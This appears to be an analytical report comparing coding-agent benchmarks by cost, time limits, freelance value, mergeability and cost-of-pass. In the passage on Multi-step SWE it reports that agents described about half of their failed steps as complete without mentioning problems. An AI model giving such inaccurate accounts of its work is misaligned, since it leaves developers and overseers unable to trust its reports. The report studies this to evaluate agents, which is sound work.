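A step limit caps the number of calls to the model, regardless of what each call costs. It favours agents that do a lot in each step, for example by putting several commands into one script. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a limit of 120 steps would have stopped a typical mini-swe-agent run (141 steps) but not a typical Claude Code run (104), although the two cost almost the same. Steps taken by helper agents can also go uncounted. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, but counted only those in the main conversation.

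A dollar limit favours cheap models and harnesses that use the cache well. In Zero2Repo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 20 cents per task and Opus 5.5 more than $10, so a $1 limit would hardly affect DeepSeek but would stop most Opus runs early. In the 50-step caching example from the start of the report, the run cost $1.49 with caching and $8.10 without, so a $5 limit would stop the agent after 38 steps if caching failed. A dollar limit is the closest to what a buyer cares about, but the results change whenever a provider changes its prices.

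A time limit favors fast models and fast servers. Qwen3.8 Max solved six of the 17 Zero2Repo tasks, ran out of time on ten, and did not submit a program for the remaining one. Every program it submitted passed all the tests. Its low score reflects its speed more than the quality of its finished work, although the unfinished tasks were probably harder. Hardware can also slow an agent down. On the Shandong researchers' own servers, Claude Code took about twice as long per step as the other harnesses, so the researchers doubled its time limit for most of those runs.

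More time does not always help. When Liu and Han raised the time limit for OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B from 96 minutes to ten hours, the number of attempts that timed out fell from 12 to zero, but the number solved rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89.

The effect of a limit also depends on how the benchmark grades an agent that reaches it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) stops each agent after 20 minutes and grades whatever patch exists, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 does the same after 50 minutes. This rewards agents that write a rough fix early and improve it later. Zero2Repo gives a zero to any agent that has not submitted by the limit, which favours agents that keep track of the time.

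### FrontierSWE and its 20-hour budget

FrontierSWE gives agents 60 times as long as *Harness or Model?* does. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, which include rewriting Git in the programming language Zig and training a weather forecasting model. Each agent attempts every task five times, with up to 20 hours per attempt. Evaluating one model therefore takes up to 3,400 hours of running time.

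Each attempt scores between 0 and 100%, and the headline figure is the average over all attempts and tasks. A near miss therefore earns partial credit, whereas in Zero2Repo it scores zero. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five attempts, which shows how much an agent's results vary, and the average cost and duration per task.

Five attempts per task help mainly in comparing models on the same tasks. If scores on one task typically vary by 15 points from run to run, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.6 points with one attempt per task and 1.6 with five. As with DeepSWE, repeated attempts help much less in predicting how a model would perform on other projects.

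All models run at maximum reasoning effort in the benchmark's own minimal harness, proximus. A generous budget removes most of the penalty for slowness, but it can't correct for a harness that suits one model better than another.

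## SWE-Lancer, GitTaskBench and the value of finished work

The cost of a run is hard to judge without a price for the result, since $10 is cheap for a $1,000 job but not for a $5 one. Two benchmarks from 2025 include such a price. SWE-Lancer credits an agent with what clients paid freelancers for the same jobs, and GitTaskBench starts from the market price of the work and subtracts the cost of the run.

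### A million dollars of freelance jobs

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes over 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork. Clients paid $1 million in total for the jobs, which ranged from a $50 bug fix to a $32,000 new feature. According to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, an independent implementation of the benchmark, all the jobs involve the public code of one company, Expensify.

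In a coding task, the agent gets the job description and Expensify's code and has to fix the bug or build the feature. OpenAI paid 100 professional engineers to write browser-based end-to-end tests and check each one in three rounds. The agent can call a tool that rebuilds the application and runs a scripted user session, so it can see how a change behaves before submitting it.

In a manager task, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and picks one, without writing any code. It succeeds if it picks the same one as the manager who originally handled the job. These tasks also have a price.

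Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at launch. Engineering Enablement's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?* reports that it solved 33.7% of the tasks and earned about $403,000, with success rates of 47% on manager tasks and 21.1% on coding tasks. (The Decoder gives 44.9% and 26.2%, apparently for the smaller public set.) Those rates imply that about two thirds of Claude's successes were on manager tasks, which involve choosing between proposals. Guessing among four proposals would succeed a quarter of the time, so total earnings are a poor measure of functional accuracy, and the coding success rate is a much better one.

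OpenAI's o1 solved 16.5% of tasks with one attempt and 46.5% with seven. If every task had the same 16.5% chance of success, seven independent attempts would have solved about 72%, so some tasks were probably much too hard for the model.

### How payment weighting reverses a ranking

Suppose two agents attempt ten jobs, eight bug fixes and two large features.

| | Price each | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
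|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bug fixes | $100 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 features | $1,600 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of jobs | | 80% | 50% |
| Earnings | | $800 | $3,500 |

Agent A solves a larger share of the jobs, but Agent B earns more than four times as much. A company with a long list of small bugs would still prefer A.

The effect is milder in the real launch results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 34% of the tasks but earned 40% of the money, because the tasks it completed paid about $800 on average, compared with about $600 for those it failed.

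Weighting by payment also makes a score noisier, because a few expensive jobs can decide it. One $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 fixes at $50. If an agent has the same chance of success on every job, the score is about as reliable as an unweighted score on

(sum of prices)² / (sum of squared prices)

equally priced jobs. For the ten jobs in the table, that is $4,000² / 5,200,000, or about three jobs. The standard error at a 50% success rate rises from 16 points to 28.

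### From dollars to percentages

OpenAI revised the dataset in July 2025 so that agents no longer needed internet access. The revised public set has 198 coding tasks and 265 manager tasks, and Inspect Evals leaves out three of the coding tasks because they are faulty.

A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported that GPT-5 earned $112,000 on the public coding tasks, o3 $86,000, GPT-5 mini $75,000 and GPT-4.1 $34,000. GPT-5 mini earned two thirds as much as GPT-5, and its tokens cost a fifth as much.

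By February 2026 OpenAI had switched to percentages. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) lists 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2, without specifying whether these are shares of the tasks or of the money. GPT-4o had solved 8.0% of the public coding tasks at launch, so progress was fast either way, even allowing for the revised dataset. The order of the newer models is less certain. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex is about 1.3 standard errors if the percentages are shares of 198 tasks, and the uncertainty is larger if they are shares of the money.

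### GitTaskBench and the alpha value

SWE-Lancer's earnings leave out the cost of running the agent, which *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes. In each of its 54 tasks, the agent gets an existing GitHub project and a practical job to do with it, such as colouring an old photograph, transcribing speech or extracting tables from a PDF. The agent has to install the project, work out how to use it and deliver the finished file. Installation and other setup problems caused 65% of the failures.

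Scripts run two checks on each task's output. The completion rate is the share of tasks whose output exists and has a readable format. The pass rate is the share whose output also meets a quality threshold, such as a minimum signal-to-noise ratio for cleaned-up speech.

The alpha value is the average net benefit over n tasks:

α = (1/n) × the sum of (T × MV × Q − C)

- T is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.
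- MV is the market value, taken from prices on Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.
- Q is the quality of the output relative to a human's. Five raters choose between 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the majority decides.
- C is the cost of the run, counting only charges for the model.

Restoring an old photograph costs about $10 on Fiverr. If an agent spends 50 cents and the raters put its result close to a human's (0.75), the task contributes

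1 × $10 × 0.75 − $0.50 = $7.00.

If the agent produces nothing usable, the task contributes −$0.50.

T depends on completion, not on passing the quality test. A readable but poor restoration with a Q of 0.25 would therefore contribute $2.00, even though the client might well refuse to pay for it and SWE-Lancer would score it at $0.

### Which agents came out ahead

Ni and colleagues calculated alpha for three models in the OpenHands harness, using token prices from June 2025. All three had a positive alpha overall. The last two columns of the table combine the published averages for the 18 projects.

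| Model | Pass rate | Cost per task | Projects with positive alpha | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | $0.94 | 14 of 18 | $11.88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.9% | $1.31 | 11 of 18 | $7.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7% | $8.95 | 12 of 18 | $6.54 |

Ni and colleagues write that DeepSeek V3 delivered the highest overall benefit, but their project scores add up to $642 for GPT-4.1 and $425 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek would also lose second place to Claude without one task, a video-analysis job with a market value of $150. DeepSeek gained $95.54 on that task, while Claude lost 48 cents.

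Most of the losses came from cheap jobs. Claude lost an average of $11.13 on three tasks that involved turning pictures or video into cartoons, for which freelancers charge $10 to $20. Revenue can't be negative, so running Claude on these tasks must have cost an average of at least $11.13 each.

The most accurate agent is missing from the alpha analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands passed 48.1% of the tasks at $29.80 each, but the average market value of the 54 tasks is about $27, so it would have lost money on an average task even if its work were perfect. In SWE-Agent, the same model passed 42.6% at $1.67. If the passed tasks had average prices and full quality, the model would gain about $10 per task in SWE-Agent and lose about $17 in OpenHands, so the choice of harness alone could determine whether the model was worth using. The published costs cover only runs that produced a usable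 file, so including the other runs could change both figures.

Knowing the market value of a task also helps in setting time limits. With GPT-4o in OpenHands, raising the limit per step from two minutes to 20 increased the pass rate from 13.0% to 35.2% and the cost per task from $0.68 to $2.65. At the average market value, the additional passes are worth about $6 per task, for $2 of extra spending. Raising the limit further to 30 minutes added $3.87 to the cost but produced no additional passes.

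Alpha is laborious to calculate because people have to rate every output. *EnvX* (2025), a study of another agent system, reused GitTaskBench's tasks, completion rate, pass rate and token counts, but not alpha.

### What a freelance price measures

A freelance price is what one buyer paid in one market at one time. In Frontside's *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath*, an interview about Expensify's programme, Lath describes offering "$500 or $1,000 or whatever it is" to anyone who fixes a given bug. Another company might value the same fix at ten times as much, or decide not to fix the bug at all. GitTaskBench draws on several marketplaces, but its prices still range from $5 to $30 for colouring a photograph and from $80 to $200 for speech recognition. Agents can also lower these prices. If software restores photographs for 50 cents, freelancers may not be able to charge $10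 for long, and an alpha based on the old price would overstate the saving.

Valuing a task by hourly wages can give a very different figure from its market price. DeScratch, a GitTaskBench project that removes scratches from photographs, took a PhD student about two hours to understand and use. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that work is worth $60, but freelancers charge $5 to $10 for such jobs, presumably because they already have the tools and experience. A company that values agents by the hours its own staff would need can easily overestimate its savings.

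Wages or freelance prices put an upper limit on the value of an agent's work only if the buyer would otherwise hire a person. A company that could pay a developer $500 to build a feature saves at most $500 when an agent builds it, even if the feature later earns millions. If nobody would have paid for the work, it may be worth far less than the freelance price. If no developer is available during an outage, a fix may be worth far more. And if another agent can do the job for a dollar, using this one saves the buyer at most about a dollar.

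### What a failed attempt costs the buyer

A failed attempt earns nothing in SWE-Lancer and loses only the cost of the run in GitTaskBench. A real buyer may also lose time, or discover the fault after customers do. If F is this additional cost, V the value of a success and p the chance of success, the expected value of an attempt is

pV − C − (1 − p)F.

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a $500 job and each run costs $3, an attempt is worth $247 on average, assuming no other costs. If a developer paid $60 an hour spends an hour discovering that failed work is faulty, the value falls to $217. If faulty work instead typically causes $600 of damage, the buyer loses an average of $53 per attempt. An agent that reports its failures can therefore be worth more than one with the same pass rate that always delivers something.

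The original freelancers also had to do more than pass tests to get paid. According to Mintlify's *Getting started* page for Expensify contributors, payment comes seven or more days after the change reaches production. Code that passes SWE-Lancer's tests may never reach production, for example if a reviewer rejects it, so the agent's reported earnings are an upper estimate of what its work would have brought in.

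### Cheap runs and expensive jobs

Runs of newer models often cost very little compared with the price of the jobs. Revelo, which sells training data and evaluations to AI labs, describes 20 private freelance jobs in the same format on its *SWE-Lancer* page. One is a desktop interface with login, registration, and light and dark themes, which has to pass every required test. Revelo records the price of each job but weights all the jobs equally. Its *Code Index* averages three runs per job.

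The table uses four of Revelo's results. The cost per run is correct only if the published totals cover all 60 runs. The last two columns show the average net value of an attempt at job prices of $500 and $5, assuming that a pass earns the full price and a failure loses only the cost of the run.

| Model and harness | Pass rate | Cost per run | Net value, $500 job | Net value, $5 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
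| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Terminus-2 | 51.7% | $1.07 | $257 | $1.51 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 51.7% | $2.73 | $256 | −$0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45.0% | $3.95 | $221 | −$1.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 38.3% | $0.04 | $192 | $1.88 |

On $5 jobs, the cost of the run matters so much that the least accurate of the four models ranks first. On $500 jobs, the models rank by pass rate, and running costs only separate the two that tie. At that price, the quality rating is almost all that alpha adds to SWE-Lancer's earnings measure. One step on the rating scale is worth $125 on a completed $500 job, over 30 times the cost of the most expensive run here. If every agent can produce a readable file, T is always 1 and alpha depends almost entirely on the raters' scores.

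For expensive jobs, earnings from work that passes its tests are therefore the more useful of the two measures for telling agents apart, if there are enough jobs. Revelo's 20 jobs are too few, because the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is about 11 points, or $56 on a $500 job. Even the gap between Luna and the leaders could be due to chance.

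## Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

SWE-Lancer credits an agent with the full price of a job once its code passes the tests, but Expensify paid its freelancers only after their changes had reached production. Before a change gets there, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. A change can do what the client asked and still lack tests, break the project's conventions or fix only one of two copies of a bug, and someone then has to spend time correcting it.

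### METR's review in 2025

In August 2025, METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared test results with a manual review. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

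The researchers then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the developers' own fix online. They considered a change mergeable only if it had none of five kinds of fault. No change met that standard, and every one had at least three kinds.

| Fault | 4 changes that passed the tests | 11 changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
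| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 50% | 64% |

The maintainers' tests detected faults in core functionality, with one exception. The other faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed, so the test results were almost no help in identifying them.

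METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes, and always at least 15 minutes, to make a passing change mergeable. The average is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the original work. Across all 15 changes, passing or not, the average was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by reviewers who did not maintain the projects.

The finding that no passing change was mergeable rests on only four changes. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, all four would fail review one time in 16. Both projects also have strict rules on documentation and testing, and a company might accept the same code in an internal tool. The study is good evidence that passing tests and being mergeable are different standards, but weak evidence of how much they differ. The model it tested is also long obsolete.

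### How FrontierCode scores a change

The more recent FrontierCode applies a similar standard to current models, with criteria fixed in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition built the first version with more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects. Each maintainer spent over 40 hours on a task and wrote down what a change would need before they would merge it. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general rules on testing and style, and has to infer the rest, as a new contributor would.

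The evaluation harness runs hidden tests for behaviour and shell commands for the build and formatting. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may add. A model grades the change for qualities such as readability against a written instruction.

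Some tasks allow many valid designs, and fixed tests might reject some of them. For these tasks, a model first adapts the tests or the application code to fit each other, and then the tests run as usual.

A change scores zero if it fails any blocking check and at least 70% if it passes them all, as in the Artificial Analysis index, which includes the benchmark.

One task, from a C++ tool for JSON schemas, shows how strict a blocking check can be. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocking check, so the change scores zero, the same as a program that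 does not compile, although another team might merge it.

### Results in October 2026

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The last column below gives the range of pass rates consistent with each version 2.0 score, calculated from the scoring rule.

| Model | Version 1.1 score | Version 2.0 score | Changes passing all blocking checks, 2.0 |
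|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 46–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 43–61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 29–41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 26–38% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 24–35% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 24–34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 19–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 18–25% |

Even the best model fails a blocking check in at least a third of its attempts. Opus 5.5 and Astra perform too similarly to rank one above the other, but both are well ahead of the rest.

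Version 2.0 has larger tasks than version 1.1, but it also has 43% more blocking checks per task, and failing any one of them gives a score of zero. The lower scores therefore do not mean that the models write worse code on larger tasks.

Cognition defines cost as the average spending per attempt at list prices, including public discounts. It places Opus 5.5 at the expensive end of the Pareto frontier and Luna, Haiku and Sol at the cheap end, and singles out GPT-6.1 Sol as especially strong for its price. It does not name Astra on the frontier, although Astra has the second-highest score.

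#### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models, including SWE-2. The main selling point in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is a result on FrontierCode 1.1, where SWE-2 scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and cost 64% less. On Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition did not write, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

The version 2.0 results make it less likely that this contrast arose because Cognition tuned SWE-2 to its own benchmark. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old tasks and 6.2 on the new ones, so the extra training helped about as much on tasks released after SWE-2. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth in the table because Kimi K3 did so badly on version 2.0. Cognition published that result even though it made its own product look worse.

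### How far to trust the judge

A wrong verdict matters most on a blocking check, where a false failure takes away the whole score.

Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, to find checks that were too lenient, and then write a valid but unusual solution, to find checks that were too rigid. Devin searched for further loopholes. The task's author also had to write four solutions of different quality, and their scores on the rubric had to be spread between 0 and 100%.

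There is little published evidence that this worked. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they describe the 81% as a reduction in all grading errors relative to several benchmarks, so it is unclear what they measured. They don't report how often the model judge agrees with the maintainers, which would be the most direct test.

Other research gives reason for caution. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to review 2,180 finished implementations each, half of them wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, Kimi K3 and two GLM models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. One measure of a reviewer's skill is

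J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1,

which is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. No model got above 0.15.

FrontierCode's judge has an easier task than the reviewers in BOBA, which had to find an unknown fault on their own. The judge answers a specific question from a maintainer, such as whether long warnings go through `LOG_WARNING` from start to finish. FrontierCode also checks most behaviour with hidden tests. The BOBA result is a stronger argument against letting one agent approve another's work without tests than against FrontierCode's rubrics.

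Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks as Cognition in its own harness, with GPT-6 Luna grading against the rubrics, and its scores for Opus 5.5 and Astra are within a point of Cognition's. The scores therefore don't seem to depend much on who runs the benchmark. But both companies use the same rubrics, so a bad criterion would affect both sets of results. Both also rely on Opus 5.5 to decide whether suspicious passes were cheating, including passes by Opus 5.5 itself.

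Outsiders cannot inspect the rubrics, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models won't train on them. Dan and colleagues reviewed the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or discarded two thirds of them, but nobody outside Cognition can review FrontierCode in the same way. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and checks for leaked solutions. Cognition describes its audits and scans for copied solutions, but others cannot verify them from a description alone.

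FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the developers merged, often because the audits found faults in the original. Some of those merged changes might well have failed FrontierCode. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors, so a 45% score does not show that an agent achieved less than half of what a competent person would.

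### Agents that build on their own code

Once a project merges a change, later work depends on it. Most benchmarks stop after one submission, so a hidden fault never affects the agent's later work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the agent 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it, version by version, to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step. A verifier grades a copy of the code after every step, and the agent continues from its own code even if the step failed. A task counts as solved only if every step passes.

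| Model | Steps passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% |

All nine models tested failed the same 38 tasks, even with four attempts each. If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others, it would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. It did much better because its successful steps were concentrated in tasks that suited it.

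Across all models, the share of attempts without a failed step fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that came right after a pass, but only 14.1% of those that came right after a failure. That gap overstates how much a fault harms later work, because hard tasks tend to have many hard steps and most of the verifiers retest earlier behaviour. An unrepaired fault can therefore cause a new step to fail on its own.

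#### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta designed BOBA to separate these effects. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 smaller requests. Every request starts a new conversation, so the agent sees the code but has no memory of writing it. After each request, BOBA runs hidden tests for all the requests so far, and the agent never learns the results.

The ten models completed 95% of requests on average when they got them one at a time. At that rate, the chance of completing 20 in a row is

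0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%,

which is close to what happened. In 39% of attempts, the agent never missed a request or broke an earlier feature. Judged only by the final state of the code, the models completed 51% of chains, because later work sometimes repaired an old fault. Opus 5.5 did best with 66.7%, and Opus 4.8 completed 39.2%.

In 23% of attempts with Opus 5.5 and 43% with Kimi K3, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request, usually a test from its own earlier work. Agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model.

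Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents write code that is hard to extend by giving each agent the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the agent. Both versions had passed every hidden test. Success rates were only about one percentage point lower on the agent's code. When the previous request had failed unnoticed, however, the failure rate on the next one rose by an average of 18 points. Requests that follow a failure are harder to begin with, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' code.

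This helps explain a result from ViBench, where most models did worse when they extended their own applications than when they extended a clean reference version. Those applications had not passed every check, so undetected faults may have been more of a problem than poor structure. BOBA's result also weakens one argument for FrontierCode's strictness. If untidy code made later changes much harder, the gap between agents' code and developers' code should have been larger. But BOBA covers only 20 requests, many of its projects are small, and the next developer in each chain was an agent. Untidy code may hinder a person who has to read it far more than it hinders an agent.

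Agents' own reports are a poor way to find the faults. In Multi-step SWE, agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without mentioning any problem. Steps reported this way failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since 26% of the steps it reported this way had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. Running out of time seldom caused failures, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

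### Review and repair as part of the price

If a run costs C in tokens and a developer with wage w spends r hours on reviewing and repairing the result, the full cost is

C + r · w.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, at $1.19 and $1.90 per run. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for a developer's time, the two would cost the same overall if the average change from Opus 5 took 43 seconds less to review and repair.

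Suppose the price gap is larger, with a cheap model costing $1 per run and an expensive one $10. Each change takes ten minutes to review. Of the cheap model's changes, 20% are mergeable, compared with 50% of the expensive model's, and a developer repairs the rest. These rates are invented, but the two repair times in the table are METR's averages for all changes and for those that passed the tests.

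| | Cheap model | Dear model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Review | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Repair, if it takes 42 minutes | $33.60 | $21.00 |
| **Full cost with 42-minute repairs** | **$44.60** | **$41.00** |
| Repair, if it takes 26 minutes | $20.80 | $13.00 |
| **Full cost with 26-minute repairs** | **$31.80** | **$33.00** |

With 42-minute repairs, the dear model is cheaper overall. With 26-minute repairs, the cheap model keeps its lead. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of mergeable changes from the cheap and the dear model, and f is the repair time in hours, the dear model is the better buy when

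(m₂ − m₁) · f · w > C₂ − C₁.

Here the break-even repair time is 30 minutes. The review time cancels out because it is the same for both models. The wage matters as much as the repair time, and at $30 an hour the cheap model would cost less overall in both cases.

The calculation assumes that both models' faults take equally long to fix. A better model might leave smaller faults, or subtler ones that take longer to find. Repair costs also have an upper limit, since a developer can discard a bad change and do the work from scratch. METR's issues took the maintainers 1.3 hours, or $78 at this wage.

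Skipping the review saves r · w on one request but can raise the cost of the next. In BOBA, an unnoticed failure made the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail. If each additional failure took 42 minutes to repair, the expected cost of the next request would rise by $4 to $8.

A useful check can be much shorter than a full code review. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair attempt after each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. A person could give that message after trying the feature for a minute or two, without reading any code. Wrongly rejecting one correct change in ten lowered completion by at most two points. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which an earlier feature broke rose by 3 to 9 points. In further tests of two models,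 naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

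## Choosing between a five-cent run and a twenty-two-dollar run

Model costs differ far more on Vibe Code Bench than the $1 and $10 in the repair example. In the table Tran and colleagues published on 3 December 2026, Muse Ember builds a web application for five cents and Claude Fable 5.2 builds one for $22.13. The score is the average share of an application's workflows that pass, under the stricter grading Vals AI introduced in November.

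| Model | Score | Cost per application | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 63.96% | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.64% | $0.58 | $0.78 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.48% | $3.23 | $4.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.52% | $22.13 | $26.50 |

Of the 53 models in the full table, 52 have a price, and nine of those are on the Pareto frontier. The four above are the frontier's convex corners, so a buyer could match or beat any of the other five at the same average cost by randomly splitting runs between two corners. Gemini 4 Neon narrowly misses being a corner because it is 0.005 points below the line between Sol and Fable, a gap smaller than the rounding in the published figures.

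Fable's high cost comes mostly from its price per token. In the leaderboard's November figures, which list the same costs for Fable, Ember and DeepSeek, Fable used 34.7 million tokens per application and Ember used 5.4 million. Fable used 6.4 times as many tokens as Ember, and its average price per token was about 69 times as high. DeepSeek used more tokens than Fable, 43.7 million, but its average price per token was about 1/48 of Fable's.

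### Cost divided by score

The simplest rule is to divide each model's cost by its score and pick the model with the lowest result. Ember then beats DeepSeek by a factor of ten and Fable by a factor of about 340. The scores hardly affect the comparison with Fable, which scores 1.3 times as high as Ember but costs 443 times as much. Even if Fable scored 100%, Ember would have the better ratio with any score above 0.23%.

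Including the cost of checking narrows Ember's advantage and can reverse it. If each check costs $2, as it now does at Vals AI, the ratio is $3.21 for Ember and $3.46 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek has the lower ratio once a check costs more than $3.12. If a developer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each application, the ratio is $15.71 for Ember and $14.17 for DeepSeek.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, build a fuller framework on the same ratio. If one attempt by model m at problem p costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, they define the cost-of-pass as

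v(m, p) = C / R.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, a buyer needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success, so the cost-of-pass, v, is the expected cost of one correct solution. Erol and colleagues calculate it separately for each problem, whereas cost per success is calculated over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model charges $1 per attempt, solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Its cost per success is $2, but its cost-of-pass is $1 on the problems it solves and infinite on the others.

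Adding a human expert who can solve every problem for a fee keeps the average finite. The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest price at which any available model or the expert can solve it. If the expert charges $20, the model in the example brings the average down to $10.50.

Including the cost of an expert to solve the problems a model fails can reverse a ranking of models. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o mini cost about $0.0006 per attempt and solved 15% of the problems, while o3-mini cost about $0.02 and solved 77%. GPT-4o mini has the lower cost divided by accuracy. But with an expert as backup, the average problem cost $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, because GPT-4o mini left many more problems for the expert to solve.

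Which model is cheaper can therefore depend on the expert's wage. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 was slightly cheaper than o3-mini at American wages ($8.07 against $8.18), but o3-mini was cheaper at Indian wages ($4.13 against $4.24). Lower wages make a model's failures less expensive, which generally favours cheap models.

Without a charge for failure, cost-of-pass has the same weakness as the simple ratio. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, guess at random on GPQA Diamond, and its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. They suggest excluding such entries, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failed attempts. Guessing will not produce a working web application, but a very cheap model that usually fails can still score well on the ratio if the cost of finding its failures is left out.

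The full method needs repeated attempts at every task, but the December table gives only one average per model. Erol and colleagues also leave verification out of their main results, treat every outcome as pass or fail, and assume the expert never makes a mistake.

### The price of one more point

Instead of dividing the whole cost by the whole score, a buyer can ask what each step up the frontier adds.

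| Step | Extra score | Extra cost | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember to DeepSeek | 10.68 points | $0.53 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek to Sol | 4.84 points | $2.65 | $0.55 |
| Sol to Fable | 4.04 points | $18.90 | $4.68 |

Each step costs roughly nine to eleven times as much per point as the one before. The table shows where returns diminish, but a buyer also needs to know what a point is worth. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make the same objection to the Pareto frontier in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that it rules out bad purchases but gives no way to choose between a cheap model that makes errors and an expensive one that makes fewer.

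Let V be the value of a fully working application, and assume for now that an application with a share s of its tests passing is worth s times V. The buyer should then pick the model with the highest

V · s − C.

A more expensive model is worth choosing when V exceeds its extra cost divided by the extra share of tests it passes. The break-even values of V are about $5 for DeepSeek over Ember, $55 for Sol over DeepSeek and $468 for Fable over Sol.

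| Value of a working application | Ember | DeepSeek | Sol | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
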